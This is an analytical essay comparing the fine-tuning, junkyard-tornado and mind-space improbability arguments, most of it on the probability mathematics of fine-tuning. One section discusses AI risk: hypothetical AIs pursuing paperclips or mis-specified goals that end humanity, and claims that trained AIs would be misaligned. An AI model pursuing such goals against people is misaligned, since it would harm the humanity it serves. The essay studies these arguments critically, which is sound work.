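# Improbability arguments about fine-tuning, evolution and the goals of AI

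## What do the three improbability arguments say, and what form do they share?

People who make an improbability argument start from a large collection of possibilities, observe that very few of them have some property, and conclude that the property is unlikely to arise by chance. Some physicists and philosophers ask why the constants of nature permit life when slightly different values apparently would not. Opponents of evolution have compared the emergence of complex living things to a tornado assembling an aircraft from scrap. A newer argument concerns artificial intelligence (AI). Its proponents reason that possible minds are so many and so varied that an AI is unlikely to end up with goals humans could live with. Critics have examined the two older arguments for decades, and their findings are a useful guide to where the newer one might be weak.

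### Fine-tuning

A constant of nature is a number, such as the strength of a force, that physicists have to measure because their theories do not predict it. The production of carbon shows why some of these numbers have attracted attention. Stars make carbon in two steps. Two helium nuclei collide and form beryllium, and a third helium nucleus must join them before the highly unstable beryllium falls apart. The astronomer Fred Hoyle studied this bottleneck in 1951 and predicted that carbon must have an energy level at the value needed to make the second step fast enough. According to *The Fine-Tuning Argument* (Landsman, 2015), the force between the particles of the nucleus must be within about one part in a thousand of its actual strength for stars to produce carbon and oxygen in the observed amounts, which are also the amounts life needs. A constant's life-permitting range is the set of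 values at which life could exist if the other constants kept their actual values.

Hoyle drew a strong conclusion from facts like these. In a passage that Korthof (1999), in *A memorable misunderstanding*, found in the books and reviews of intelligent-design advocates, Hoyle wrote that "a superintellect has monkeyed with physics", and he thought the numbers "so overwhelming as to put this conclusion almost beyond question". The fine-tuning argument in its usual form claims less than that:

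1. The nuclear force could have had any strength within some wide range.
2. Life could exist only if the strength fell within a very narrow part of that range.
3. No strength in the range was more likely than any other.
4. So if chance fixed the strength, a universe without life was by far the more probable result.
5. Life exists, so the strength of the force needs some explanation other than chance.

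Landsman, a mathematical physicist, lists the usual candidates for that explanation: a designer, a multiverse of innumerable universes with different constants, or some necessity in the laws themselves. Others accept blind chance. Landsman himself rejects the argument and thinks the demand for an explanation is misguided. He also points out that anyone who makes the argument has to decide what may vary and what counts as life. They can hold the laws fixed and change a few numbers, or imagine entirely different laws, and they can take life to mean self-replicating molecules or minds like Newton's. Both choices affect how small the life-permitting part looks. Premise 3 also has a mathematical problem when the range of possible strengths has no upper limit.

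### The tornado in the junkyard

The aircraft example also comes from Hoyle. In *The Intelligent Universe* (1983), he imagined a whirlwind passing through a junkyard that contained all the parts of a Boeing 747, and asked how likely it was to leave behind an aircraft ready to fly. Ebon Musings' *The Tornado in the Junkyard* quotes his answer that the chance is "So small as to be negligible", even with enough junkyards to fill the universe.

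Hoyle was writing about the origin of life and not about evolution. By his reckoning the first cell needed about two thousand enzymes, the proteins that drive a cell's chemistry, and the encyclopedia entry *Junkyard tornado* quotes him on the tiny chance of obtaining them all "in a random trial". He concluded that life could not have had a random beginning, and he favoured the idea that it reached Earth from space. His reasoning comes to this:

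1. Even the simplest cell needs a great many parts in a particular arrangement.
2. Almost every other arrangement of the same material is lifeless.
3. Natural processes arrange the material at random and in one go.
4. So natural processes would almost never produce a cell.

Creationists then turned the comparison against evolution, replacing the first cell with eyes or whole animals. Korthof traces it through dozens of books, where the 747 sometimes becomes a 707 or a Concorde and several defenders of evolution forget that Hoyle was talking about the first life. The change of subject matters for premise 3, because evolution gradually modifies structures that already exist. The Talk.Origins Archive's *Claim CF002.1* (2001) therefore calls the analogy irrelevant to evolution. The entry finds that it fits the origin of life somewhat better, but rejects it there too. People now use "tornado argument"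 for both versions, meaning the claim that complex life could no more arise by natural processes than the whirlwind could build the aircraft.

### Mind space and its two readings

Mind space is the set of all possible minds. The AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky drew a map of it in his 2008 essay *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*. All humans together form a tiny dot on the map. The dot is surrounded by minds that are smarter than humans but still recognisably people, and then by everything such people might grow into. The rest of the map holds minds stranger still. It makes sense to ask what humans are like because they share a brain architecture. But two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia, so Yudkowsky regarded "What will AIs do?" as a trick question.

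He estimated the number of possible minds by considering only those that take a trillion bits or less to specify. A bit is a single yes-or-no choice, and each further bit doubles the number of possibilities, so there are roughly 2 to the power of a trillion such minds, a number about 300 billion digits long. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, an entry on a site of explanatory articles, uses a smaller figure of a billion yes-or-no design choices, which gives at least 2 to the power of a billion minds.

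Two quite different conclusions might follow from numbers like these, and much of the quarrel over mind space is about which one its proponents mean. The weaker conclusion, which may be called the possibility reading, is the one Yudkowsky himself drew in 2008. His stated moral was to resist the temptation to "generalize over all of mind design space". A claim that every mind does something has 2 to the power of a trillion chances to be false, and a claim that at least one mind does it has as many chances to be true. As premises:

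1. Mind space contains an enormous number of minds with very different makeups.
2. For almost any consistent property, some of these minds have it and others lack it.
3. So no claim about what all AIs will want is safe, and an AI hostile or indifferent to humans is possible.

By the same reasoning, a kind AI is possible too. Arbital's entry on the width of mind space says that even if most minds would have some unwelcome property, there may still be an unusual design without it. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* also makes a claim only about what is possible, which is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The entry "just asserts that the space of possible designs contains AIs that make paperclips", along with AIs that are nice. It doesn't cover what a human researcher would want to build. For policy, this means that people can build a nice AI but can also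 try and fail.

The huge numbers support the argument less than they seem to, because a large number of possible cases makes an exception more likely only if the property varies among them. Half of all numbers with up to a trillion binary digits are even, which gives the claim that every even number is divisible by two an astronomical number of chances to be false, yet it has no exceptions. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives a better argument for the possibility reading that doesn't rely on counting. Suppose a system can work out how many paperclips would result from each action open to it. If its answers are connected to its controls so that it always takes the action with the highest count, it becomes an agent that pursues only paperclips, and the better its predictions, the more powerful it is. This shows that intelligence does not guarantee agreeable goals,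 but not how often intelligent systems would lack them.

The probability reading goes further, to the claim that people should expect AIs to have disagreeable goals. The alternative is friendly goals, meaning goals whose pursuit by a very powerful AI would leave humanity alive and flourishing. The early text that comes closest to this reading is *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, where Yudkowsky worked. It contains the remark that a superintelligence with a "randomly generated utility function" would do nothing with the galaxy that humans would find worthwhile. A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes and so determines what an agent pursues.

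MIRI's first reason is that human values take a long description, so a random draw is unlikely to hit on them. Its second is that a near miss does not help much. Someone who dials nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly is no closer to reaching the right person. Similarly, aliens with nearly all human values but very little capacity for boredom might spend their resources on replaying a single best experience with slight variations. If this is right, friendly goals are a small share of possible goals, and almost none of the goals close to them are acceptable.

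But the remark only concerns what a random utility function would lead to, and MIRI does not say that a real AI would get its goals that way. In the same text, MIRI says that people can build a friendly AI, given a lot of work and cleverness. "Random" also has no definite meaning until someone specifies how the utility function is drawn. One way, described in the Alignment Forum's entry *random utility function*, is to write utility functions as computer programs and draw among them by a rule that favours simple ones. Under a different rule, the same goals could have a different probability.

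Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, dropped the condition in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and made a claim about probability that applies to real AIs. They write that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained", in a sentence that Gyges quotes in *Counting Arguments and AI*.

The companion site to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is more cautious than the book. Its page *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* calls the right kind of caring about humans "a small, narrow target" and gives examples of how an AI could miss it while wanting something that sounds right, such as free people getting what they want. The AI might grant every wish until somebody wishes for the end of humanity. It might hold people forever to the values of the 2020s, or count nearly all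 life forms equally and build a paradise for nematodes. But Yudkowsky and Soares also write that the target is not impossible to hit. They blame haste and current methods, since engineers grow an AI through training and can't specify what it wants. They are therefore making two claims, that there are many ways to fail and that developers aim badly. The second matters more, because a long list of possible failures is no threat if the method reliably avoids them.

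The mind-space argument, properly so called, is the inference on the probability reading:

1. Mind space contains minds with almost any goals.
2. Friendly goals occupy a tiny part of it.
3. The process that gives a powerful AI its goals is no more likely to land in that part than its small size would suggest.
4. So a powerful AI is unlikely to have friendly goals.

None of the proponents' texts above states premise 3 in quite those words, but without it or a similar premise, the size of mind space is irrelevant to the conclusion.

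### The form they share

A die roll illustrates the form the three arguments share. The die's six faces are the space of possibilities. The target is the part of that space whose probability is in question, such as a six. A measure assigns a size to sets of possibilities, and it is a probability measure if the whole space has size 1. The uniform measure gives equal size to each item of a finite list, or to equal intervals of a continuous range, so here it gives each face 1/6. The usual reason for choosing it is the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them.

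If the die is loaded so that it lands on six half the time and on each of the other faces one time in ten, the probability of a six rises from 1/6 to 1/2, even though six is still only one of six faces. A player who doesn't know about the loading may reasonably keep saying 1/6. That figure reflects the player's ignorance, and a few dozen throws would correct it.

A small target can also become a likely result with a fair die. Suppose the player throws until a six comes up, with ten throws at most. Each throw is as random as before, but the player ends up with a six with probability 1 − (5/6)¹⁰, or about 84 percent. This is a simple selection process, meaning one that keeps some candidates and discards others by a criterion, so that its results are not random draws from the whole space. Yudkowsky relies on the same idea in his 2013 paper. He describes optimisation as the ability to hit narrow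 targets in a search space, and one of his examples is natural selection, which produces DNA far fitter than a randomised string would be. On his own account, then, one can infer little about the chance of hitting a target from its narrowness until one knows what the process selects for.

Let *S* be the space, *T* the target and *μ* the measure, with *μ*(*S*) finite. The target's share of the space is *μ*(*T*)/*μ*(*S*), and *P*(*T*) is the probability that the process producing the outcome lands in the target. Each argument establishes, or tries to establish, that the share is small, and then concludes that *P*(*T*) is small. This step is valid if the process draws from the space according to the measure, as a fair die does. With the loaded die, the share is still 1/6 but *P*(*T*) is 1/2.

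| | Fine-tuning argument | Tornado argument | Mind-space argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | Possible values of a constant | Possible arrangements of an organism's material | Possible minds |
| Target | Life-permitting range | Working organisms | Friendly goals |
| Measure | Equal size for equal intervals | Equal size for each arrangement | Seldom stated; often a count of designs |
| Assumed process | Chance fixes the value once | Random assembly in one go | A random draw, or training that aims no better |
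| Conclusion | A life-permitting universe is improbable by chance | Complex life is improbable by natural processes | An AI with friendly goals is improbable |

The three arguments differ most in the bottom row. The two older arguments start from a known outcome, that life exists, and use its low probability as evidence against chance or against natural processes. In the AI argument, the low probability is a forecast, because nobody has yet seen what goals a very powerful AI would have.

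The critic SE Gyges compares the mind-space argument to the tornado argument, calling it the same "counting argument" that creationists use, with AIs that kill everyone in place of proteins that do not work. According to Gyges, people who make either argument wrongly assume a random draw from a vast space, when evolution and AI developers start from what they already have and search from there.

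## Why does a narrow life-permitting range not yield a small probability?

The third premise of the fine-tuning argument is that no strength of the nuclear force was more likely than any other. When the range of possible values is bounded, the probability is easy to calculate. Pruss (2003), in *Fine and Coarse Tuning, Renormalizability and Probabilistic Reasoning*, imagines a constant that equals 12.4 in some unit and must lie between 8.0 and 20.2 for life to exist. If it could have had any value between 0 and 1,000,000, a uniform measure gives the life-permitting range a probability of 12.2 in a million.

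A problem arises when the range of possible values has no upper limit. It is logically possible for a force to be a trillion times stronger than it is. The philosopher John Leslie, whose 1989 book *Universes* is an influential defence of the fine-tuning argument, uses "possible" in this sense. In a stricter sense, a value is possible only if it agrees with the laws and constants as physicists find them, but then the actual value is the only possible one and its probability is 1.

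McGrew, McGrew and Vestrup (2001), in *Probabilities and the Fine-Tuning Argument*, and Colyvan, Garfield and Priest (2005), in *Problems with the Argument from Fine Tuning*, argued that premise 3 does not lead to a small probability if the range of possible values is unlimited. Both groups accept for the sake of argument that the life-permitting ranges are narrow, but object to the mathematics that follows.

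### Equal probabilities on an endless range

Cut the number line at the whole numbers, so that it falls into intervals of length 1: from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, and so on without end in both directions. If no value is favoured, every interval must have the same probability, *p*. The constant has to lie in exactly one of them, so the probabilities should add up to 1. Countable additivity, a standard axiom of probability theory, says that the probability of the whole line is the sum of the probabilities of these separate pieces, even though there are infinitely many:

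*P*(whole line) = *p* + *p* + *p* + …

The sum is 0 if *p* is 0 and infinite if *p* is greater than 0, however small, so no choice of *p* makes the total 1. If *p* is one in a billion, for example, the first billion intervals already add up to 1, and infinitely many remain. Leaving out the negative numbers does not help, because the positive half of the line also contains infinitely many intervals.

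No uniform probability measure exists on an endless line. A measure is normalizable if its total is finite, because dividing by that total then gives probabilities. Ordinary length is a uniform measure, but an endless line has infinite length, so length is not normalizable there. Philosophers call this the normalizability problem. The target's share of the space, *μ*(*T*)/*μ*(*S*), has an infinite denominator. Considering several constants at once adds dimensions but leaves the total infinite. In the 2003 version of their paper, in the anthology *God and Design*, McGrew, McGrew and Vestrup compare the life-permitting region to a grain of sand in an endless space, where it takes up no finite proportion of the whole.

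An interval of any length contains as many real numbers as the entire line, so counting the possible values cannot show that few of them permit life. That would require a way to measure ranges of values.

A more promising approach starts with a bounded range and lets it grow. Suppose the constant lies between −*N* and *N*, a range of length 2*N*, with equal probability for equal intervals. A life-permitting range of width *w* inside it has probability *w*/(2*N*). The table gives the result for a very narrow range and a very wide one.

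| Possible values | Probability if *w* = 0.001 | Probability if *w* = 10,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| −10 million to 10 million | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.5 |
| −1 billion to 1 billion | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.005 |
| −1 trillion to 1 trillion | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.000005 |
| Limit as *N* grows without end | 0 | 0 |

On every bounded range, the wide interval is ten billion times as probable as the narrow one. But its probability also approaches 0 as *N* grows. When *N* reaches 10¹⁷, it has fallen to 5 × 10⁻¹¹, the narrow interval's initial probability. In the limit, the probability is 0 for both intervals and for every other finite *w*.

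These limits do not form a standard probability measure. Every unit interval gets 0, so by countable additivity the whole line should also get 0, but its limit is 1. Using these limits as probabilities therefore requires replacing countable additivity with the weaker axiom of finite additivity, which some defenders of fine-tuning are willing to do.

### The coarse-tuning objection

Even someone who accepts the limits faces a further difficulty. Pruss imagines physicists finding that life could exist with any strength of the nuclear force from one ten-billionth of a unit to ten billion units. He expects that nobody would be amazed. McGrew and colleagues imagine a much wider life-permitting range, extending a few billion orders of magnitude (factors of ten) around the actual values. They call the inference from such a range to a designer the Coarse-Tuning Argument.

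On an endless range, the coarse-tuning argument is exactly as strong as the fine-tuning argument, because both life-permitting ranges are finite and both get the limit 0. McGrew and colleagues conclude that either both arguments succeed or both fail. They think the coarse-tuning argument is plainly bad, so they reject the fine-tuning argument as well.

The objection makes the physics irrelevant to the argument. People found fine-tuning impressive because of discoveries such as the one about the nuclear force and carbon. If every finite range has probability 0, that discovery adds nothing. The argument would need only the premise that life is impossible beyond some strength, however enormous, and we could know that with very little physics.

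It isn't clear what "narrow" means on an endless range. Colyvan and colleagues point out in a note that the size of an interval depends on the measuring scale. The two widths in the table could describe the same range, since 0.001 in one unit is 10,000,000 in a unit ten billion times smaller. If the possible values were bounded, we could instead measure the life-permitting range as a share of them, which is the same in every unit, but an endless range has no such share.

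Physicists often avoid units by comparing the range with the constant's actual value, as in the carbon case. The physics gives the width of the life-permitting range, but to turn "within one part in a thousand" into a probability, someone must also choose a range of possible values. If the possible strengths run from zero to twice the actual one, a range that extends 0.1 percent either side of the actual value has probability 1 in 1,000. If they run from zero to 2,000 times the actual one, the probability is 1 in a million.

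Leslie thought that worries about infinity were irrelevant because a bull's-eye and the rest of the target each contain infinitely many points, yet this makes the bull's-eye no easier to hit. McGrew and colleagues reply that the target has a finite area, so dividing the bull's-eye's area by it gives a probability, whereas the range of possible constants has no finite size to divide by. Experience also shows that an unskilled thrower's darts land fairly evenly, but nobody has comparable experience of universes.

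Two bounded intervals in a space like this have a ratio of lengths, as the factor of ten billion in the table shows. McGrew and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they write that there is "no way to establish ratios of regions" in it. But neither interval has a ratio to the whole space, and the fine-tuning argument depends on that ratio.

Because the two arguments are linked, someone who is sure that fine-tuning is evidence against chance may instead conclude that coarse-tuning is evidence too. Pruss accepts this conclusion. But then the narrowness of the range no longer matters, although it was what first interested most people in fine-tuning.

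### Zero, undefined or not small

Three conclusions about the probability of a life-permitting constant are easy to confuse. The probability might be zero. It might be undefined, meaning that it has no value. Or it might not be small, in which case chance could quite easily have produced a universe with life.

Colyvan and colleagues calculate that the probability of the life-permitting range is zero, which they say is "too low". The calculation was supposed to show that life was improbable, but it seems to show that life was impossible. They take this as a sign that the calculation has gone wrong.

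A defender might answer that events of probability zero can happen. If a number is drawn at random between 0 and 1, every exact value has probability zero, yet one of them comes up. Colyvan and colleagues have two replies. The first is that every other finite range also has probability zero, so the calculation does not make the life-permitting range any less probable than the others. This is the coarse-tuning objection again, and it seems right.

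Their second reply is about how to update on the evidence. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a designer given a life-permitting constant is

*P*(designer | life-permitting) = *P*(life-permitting | designer) × *P*(designer) / *P*(life-permitting)

The calculation on the number line assumed that no value was favoured, as the chance hypothesis says, so its result of zero is *P*(life-permitting | chance). If the overall probability of a life-permitting constant were also zero, the formula would divide by zero and give no answer, but that probability can be greater than zero if a designer is possible. Suppose someone thinks there is a one in a million chance of a designer, who would choose a life-permitting value half the time. The overall probability is then 1 in 2 million, and all of it comes from the designer, so Bayes' theorem makes the designer certain once we know the constant is life-permitting.

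This result is worse for the fine-tuning argument than an undefined one. A hypothesis that started with a probability of one in a million has become certain, and the same would happen with any finite life-permitting range, however wide. The second reply fails as Colyvan and colleagues state it, but the mistake makes little difference to their case against the argument.

McGrew and colleagues conclude instead that the probability is undefined, writing that the narrow intervals "do not yield a probability at all". This is the better description as long as one keeps both countable additivity and equal treatment of equal intervals, because the derivation shows that no probability measure satisfies both. The probability is then neither zero nor a tiny number that a defender of the fine-tuning argument could use.

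Neither paper rules out a small probability. McGrew and colleagues make this clear when they consider dropping the uniform measure. One can give the first unit interval above zero a probability of 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8, and so on, for a total of 1. The life-permitting range then has a probability of 1/2 if it fills the first interval, but less than one in two billion if it fills the thirty-first. Other rules of this kind put nearly all the probability inside the life-permitting range, or almost none. Each gives a definite answer but favours some values over others, which premise 3 was meant to prevent. McGrew and colleagues see no non-arbitrary way to choose among these rules.

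Colyvan and colleagues go beyond the mathematics when they conclude that, since nobody has shown the universe to be improbable, its fine-tuning needs no explanation. People also look for explanations of things to which they assign no probability, so a safer conclusion is that one reason for demanding an explanation has failed.

Fumagalli (2025), in *The Universe's Fine-Tuning Does Call for Explanation*, lists both papers' objections among those he thinks fail. He holds that the argument needs no exact figures, only the judgement that fine-tuning is much less probable by chance than on some alternative, such as a multiverse or a designer. He treats these probabilities mainly as degrees of belief, which explains how someone can talk about probabilities for a single universe. But this does not by itself solve the normalizability problem, because a person whose degrees of belief obey countable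 additivity also cannot be equally confident in each of infinitely many intervals.

Colyvan and colleagues consider whether the objection would prevent any evidence from supporting a designer, since the same reasoning might assign a probability of zero even to the words "made by God" carved in English on every planet. They answer that such evidence could count if the laws of physics supplied limits and probabilities for the relevant quantities. Many questions about chance are of this more manageable kind. McGrew and colleagues give the example of how often a star has a planet with a suitable mass and axial tilt, which astronomers can in principle work out from observations. The normalizability problem does not arise there because nobody has to treat all conceivable planets as equally likely.

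### The choice of variable

If there is a good reason to limit the range, then the range is finite and a uniform probability measure exists, but it is not unique. A measure that is uniform in a constant is not uniform in its square or its logarithm, and the principle of indifference does not determine which to use.

Take a constant *k* that can lie anywhere from 1 to 10,000, and let the life-permitting range run from 10 to 100.

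- If equal intervals of *k* are equally likely, the probability of life is 90/9,999, or about 0.9 percent.
- If equal intervals of *k*² are equally likely, the possible values run from 1 to 100,000,000 and the life-permitting ones from 100 to 10,000. The probability is about 0.01 percent.
- If equal intervals of the logarithm of *k* (to base 10) are equally likely, the possible values run from 0 to 4 and the life-permitting ones from 1 to 2. The probability is 25 percent.

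The possible universes are the same in all three cases, and so are the ones with life, yet the answer changes from one in four to about one in ten thousand. A person who knows nothing about how *k* got its value has no more reason to spread the probability evenly over *k* than over its logarithm. Bertrand's paradox, a puzzle about drawing a random chord in a circle, involves the same difficulty. Landsman thinks equal probabilities look arbitrary even when there are only finitely many possible values.

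Robin Collins (2003), in *Evidence for Fine-Tuning*, acknowledges that even if the strength of gravity is fine-tuned, infinitely many functions of it are not. He therefore considers only the parameters that physicists actually use. This excludes artificial choices, such as a function invented to make the life-permitting range look wide, but it doesn't always leave just one variable. Physicists describe the strength of electromagnetism either by the charge of the electron or by the fine-structure constant, which is proportional to the square of that charge. A measure that is uniform in one is not uniform in the other.

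## Can a usable probability for the constants be restored?

The normalizability problem arises because no probability measure can combine an unbounded range of values, equal probabilities for equal intervals, and countable additivity. Assigning a probability to a life-permitting constant therefore requires giving up one of these conditions, and each option has a drawback.

### Giving up countable additivity

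Pruss still assumes that the range is infinite and that intervals of equal length are equally probable, but he requires probabilities to add up only over finitely many mutually exclusive possibilities. Every finite interval can then have probability 0, and he accepts that this makes coarse-tuning arguments sound too.

Pruss's main example is a bomb that will explode tomorrow somewhere in an infinite universe, with no region likelier than any other of the same size. He thinks people on Earth have nothing to fear, because an explosion within a thousand miles of them is less than 10⁻⁴⁴ times as likely as one in the Andromeda Galaxy, and adding more space can only lower their risk. He considers a bet that loses the player a hundred dollars if the bomb explodes within a thousand miles of Earth and otherwise pays one dollar. Before deciding, the player learns whether the explosion will be within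 10¹⁰⁰ miles. If it will, an ordinary calculation over a finite region favours the bet, and if it won't, the player is certain to win. The bet is good either way, so Pruss concludes that it is also good for a player who learns nothing.

Pruss also argues that countable additivity was never well motivated. When a number is drawn at random between 0 and 1, each exact value has probability zero, but together they have probability 1. Additivity therefore fails for collections too large to list, as everyone accepts, and he sees no reason why our degrees of belief should obey it for infinite collections that can be listed. Finite additivity has better support, because someone who violates it will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

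But finite additivity has odd results of its own. Suppose two whole numbers are drawn independently, with no number favoured, and the first is a million. Only a million of the infinitely many possible second numbers are no larger than that, so the second is larger with probability 1. The same holds for any first number. By the reasoning Pruss used for the bomb, we should therefore be sure that the second number is larger before we see either. Starting from the second number, we should be equally sure that the first is larger. Pruss's own bet avoids this contradiction because there are only two things the player could learn. A defender of his principle therefore has to limit it to cases with finitely many possible answers, which makes it less obvious than it first seemed.

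As long as we keep countable additivity, we can't avoid zeros and still rank narrow ranges below wide ones by using infinitesimals, which are numbers greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Pruss credits Timothy McGrew with showing why. If each interval of length 1 has infinitesimal probability *i*, the whole line has probability *i* + *i* + *i* + …. If we cut the line into intervals of length 2 instead, its probability is 2*i* + 2*i* + 2*i* + …, which is twice as much. The total would have to equal twice itself, so it would have to be zero.

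Pruss considers a bet that makes his view look much less attractive. A player stakes ten thousand dollars to win one dollar, and loses if a constant lies anywhere between 0 and 10¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. On his view the player should accept, but he admits that few people would. They may simply dislike risk, or they may suspect that constants are rarely that large. If they have good grounds for this suspicion, the range below 10¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ has a probability above zero, and both the normalizability problem and the coarse-tuning argument disappear. Pruss doubts that they have such grounds, since the known constants have no common origin from which to generalise. But assigning the range a probability of exactly zero is a very strong commitment, because by Bayes' theorem it makes the existence of even a very unlikely designer certain, and hardly anyone would reason that way.

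In *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems* (2021), Pruss returned to the problem and kept countable additivity. A continuous constant can't fully satisfy regularity, the requirement that every possible outcome have a probability above zero. At most ten mutually exclusive outcomes can each have a probability of at least a tenth, at most a thousand can each have at least a thousandth, and so on, so nearly all exact values must have a probability of zero. Pruss proposes choosing a measure that preserves "enough" regularity, and claims that this also resolves the normalizability problem.

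A measure of this kind can give every interval a nonzero probability. But on an infinite range it has to favour some intervals over others of equal length, so the choice of measure needs its own justification.

### Limiting the range to what physicists can calculate

Robin Collins replaces the endless comparison range, the set of alternative values against which we judge the size of the target, with a limited one. He includes only the values for which physicists can tell whether life is possible. Suppose they can work out the consequences of every strength of a force from 0 to 100 units, and life needs a strength between 1 and 2. If equal intervals have equal probabilities, the life-permitting range has a probability of 1 percent. If life could exist anywhere from 1 to 90, the figure would be 89 percent, so the width of the life-permitting range again affects its probability.

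It seems strange that the limits of our knowledge should determine a probability. The best defence is that the 1 percent is conditional: it is the probability of life given that the strength lies between 0 and 100. It requires only a comparison of two bounded intervals, so what happens at a strength of a trillion units is irrelevant. John Leslie's example of a bullet that hits the only fly on a stretch of wall relies on a similar local comparison.

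However, this probability changes with what physicists can calculate, even if the force and its life-permitting range stay the same. If a better theory lets physicists calculate up to 10,000 units, and none of the new values permits life, the probability falls from 1 percent to 0.01 percent. If they could calculate only from 0.9 to 2.1 units, it would be 83 percent. If the calculable range grew without limit, the probability of any finite range would approach zero, which brings back the coarse-tuning objection.

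A degree of belief may change as people learn more. But the values that can be assessed are not a neutral sample, because physicists built their theories to fit the actual world and trust them most near the actual values. Collins's restriction supports the claim that few of the universes we can assess have life. To derive a probability by chance from that claim, he must also assume that the constant was equally likely to fall anywhere in the range, and our ability to do the calculations is not evidence for that assumption.

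### Limits supplied by physical theory

The cosmologist Luke Barnes (2017) argues in *Fine-Tuning in the Context of Bayesian Theory Testing* that the normalizability problem affects every theory with a free parameter, not just arguments about fine-tuning. A free parameter is a number that has to be measured because the theory does not predict it. To test such a theory, physicists need a prior, a probability distribution over the parameter's possible values before the data come in.

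He compares two theories. In one, a parameter can have any value between 0 and 1 with equal probability. In the other, a symmetry makes it exactly 0.5. An experiment then finds a value of 0.45, give or take 0.2. This result has a probability of 0.4 under the first theory, because the measured interval covers 0.4 of the range, and a probability of 1 under the second, so it only slightly favours the second theory. A better experiment finds 0.50002, give or take 0.00005. This result has a probability of 0.0001 under the first theory, so it favours the second by 10,000 to 1. If the parameter in the first theory could have any value on an endless line, with none favoured, neither result would have a probability under that theory and the comparison would be impossible.

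Barnes concludes that if modern physics could not justify a normalizable prior, "We don't have a testable theory at all." This goes too far. He himself notes that physicists can often estimate a constant from data with a prior that doesn't normalize, because the troublesome factor cancels. Once they have measured the strength of gravity in one experiment, they can test the theory by using the result to predict the next one. But they still have no probability for the first measurement, which is the kind of probability the fine-tuning argument needs.

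Barnes believes that current theories do supply suitable priors. He starts by removing arbitrary units. Newton's gravitational constant can have any numerical value, depending on how we measure length, mass and time, so it makes no sense to ask how probable its value is. Planck units avoid this by setting the gravitational constant, the speed of light and the basic constant of quantum theory to 1. A single particle with the Planck mass, about 2 × 10⁻⁸ kilograms, would have a black-hole radius larger than its quantum size, and physicists can't trust their current theories at that point. Barnes therefore takes the Planck mass as the upper limit for any constant that behaves like a mass.

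One of his examples is the Higgs field, whose strength in empty space, *v*, helps determine the masses of electrons and quarks. He works with *v*² divided by the square of the Planck mass, which can range from 0 to 1:

- Below about 6 × 10⁻³⁵, protons would capture electrons and hydrogen would be unstable.
- Above about 10⁻³³, no nuclei would hold together and there would be no periodic table.
- The life-permitting range is therefore about 9.4 × 10⁻³⁴ wide, and a uniform prior gives it a probability of roughly 10⁻³³.

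Barnes prints the second limit with its inequality sign reversed, but the measured value, about 4 × 10⁻³⁴, lies between the two limits, which confirms the intended reading.

The probability depends enormously on the choice of variable. If the prior is uniform in *v* instead of *v*², the limits become 7.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ and 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁷, and the probability rises to about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷. If it is uniform in the logarithm of *v*², from 10⁻⁴⁰ up to 1, the probability is about 3 percent. Barnes chose a prior uniform in *v*² because quantum effects add terms of the order of the Planck mass squared to *v*². He calls this prior conservative, since one could argue for a prior that peaks at the Planck scale. But his reason is an expectation about where *v*² should lie, and the measured value is some 33 orders of magnitude lower. Physicists call this the hierarchy problem, and many of them take it as a sign that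 the theory is missing something.

Barnes's other example, the energy density of empty space, uses an inconsistent range. He says that the density must lie between zero and the Planck density, but his probability of 10⁻⁹⁰ comes almost entirely from negative densities, down to −10⁻⁹⁰ of the Planck density. At more negative densities, the universe would collapse within a minute at most. If we exclude negative values, as his stated range requires, life needs a density between 0 and 10⁻¹¹⁰ of the Planck density, and the probability is 10⁻¹¹⁰, which is smaller by a factor of 10²⁰.

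Many constants have no units, and the Planck scale does not always limit their values. Barnes points out that physicists expect such constants to have values not too far from 1. A prior that favours these values can cover an infinite range and still have a total probability of 1. But it drops the premise that no value was more likely than any other, and Colyvan and colleagues had objected that a defender who drops this premise needs an independent argument for the shape of the distribution. Barnes replies that physicists need some distribution anyway and can debate which one best expresses their ignorance. That describes their practice fairly, but it doesn't identify one distribution as correct.

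### Maximum entropy

Díaz-Pachón, Hössjer and Marks (2021), in *Is Cosmological Tuning Fine or Coarse?*, reject using theories to set finite limits on the values a constant could have had. They argue that a theory's breakdown at the Planck scale wouldn't show that nature could not have had a constant beyond it. They give up the uniform probability measure rather than the infinite range of values.

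In its place they use the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the distribution with the most entropy among those that fit what we know. Entropy here measures how little a distribution concentrates on particular values. On a bounded range with no other information, the principle gives the uniform distribution. For a positive number with a given average, it gives the exponential distribution, which is highest at zero and falls steadily. For a number that can be positive or negative, with a given average and spread, it gives the bell curve.

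The average is unknown, so Díaz-Pachón and colleagues try every possible average and report the highest probability that any of them gives the life-permitting range. If this upper bound is tiny, they call the constant finely tuned; otherwise, they call it coarsely tuned. They don't estimate the average from the observed constant, because observers could only see a life-permitting value.

They take the life-permitting range for the strength of gravity divided by the square of the universe's expansion rate from the physicist Paul Davies. This range extends one part in 10⁶⁰ either side of its midpoint. They use a range from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ for the size of the early universe's density variations, from which galaxies grew.

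| Quantity | Assumption | Highest probability | Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity ratio | Only positive values | About 7 × 10⁻⁶¹ | Fine |
| Gravity ratio | Positive or negative, average of zero | About 5 × 10⁻⁶¹ | Fine |
| Gravity ratio | Positive or negative, any average | 1 | Coarse |
| Early density variations | Only positive values | About 0.70 | Coarse |

The observed density variations, about 2 × 10⁻⁵, lie outside the range used for the last row. Díaz-Pachón and colleagues acknowledge this and say their range is generous to fine-tuning. With the wider range they also cite, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻², the same formula gives 0.999.

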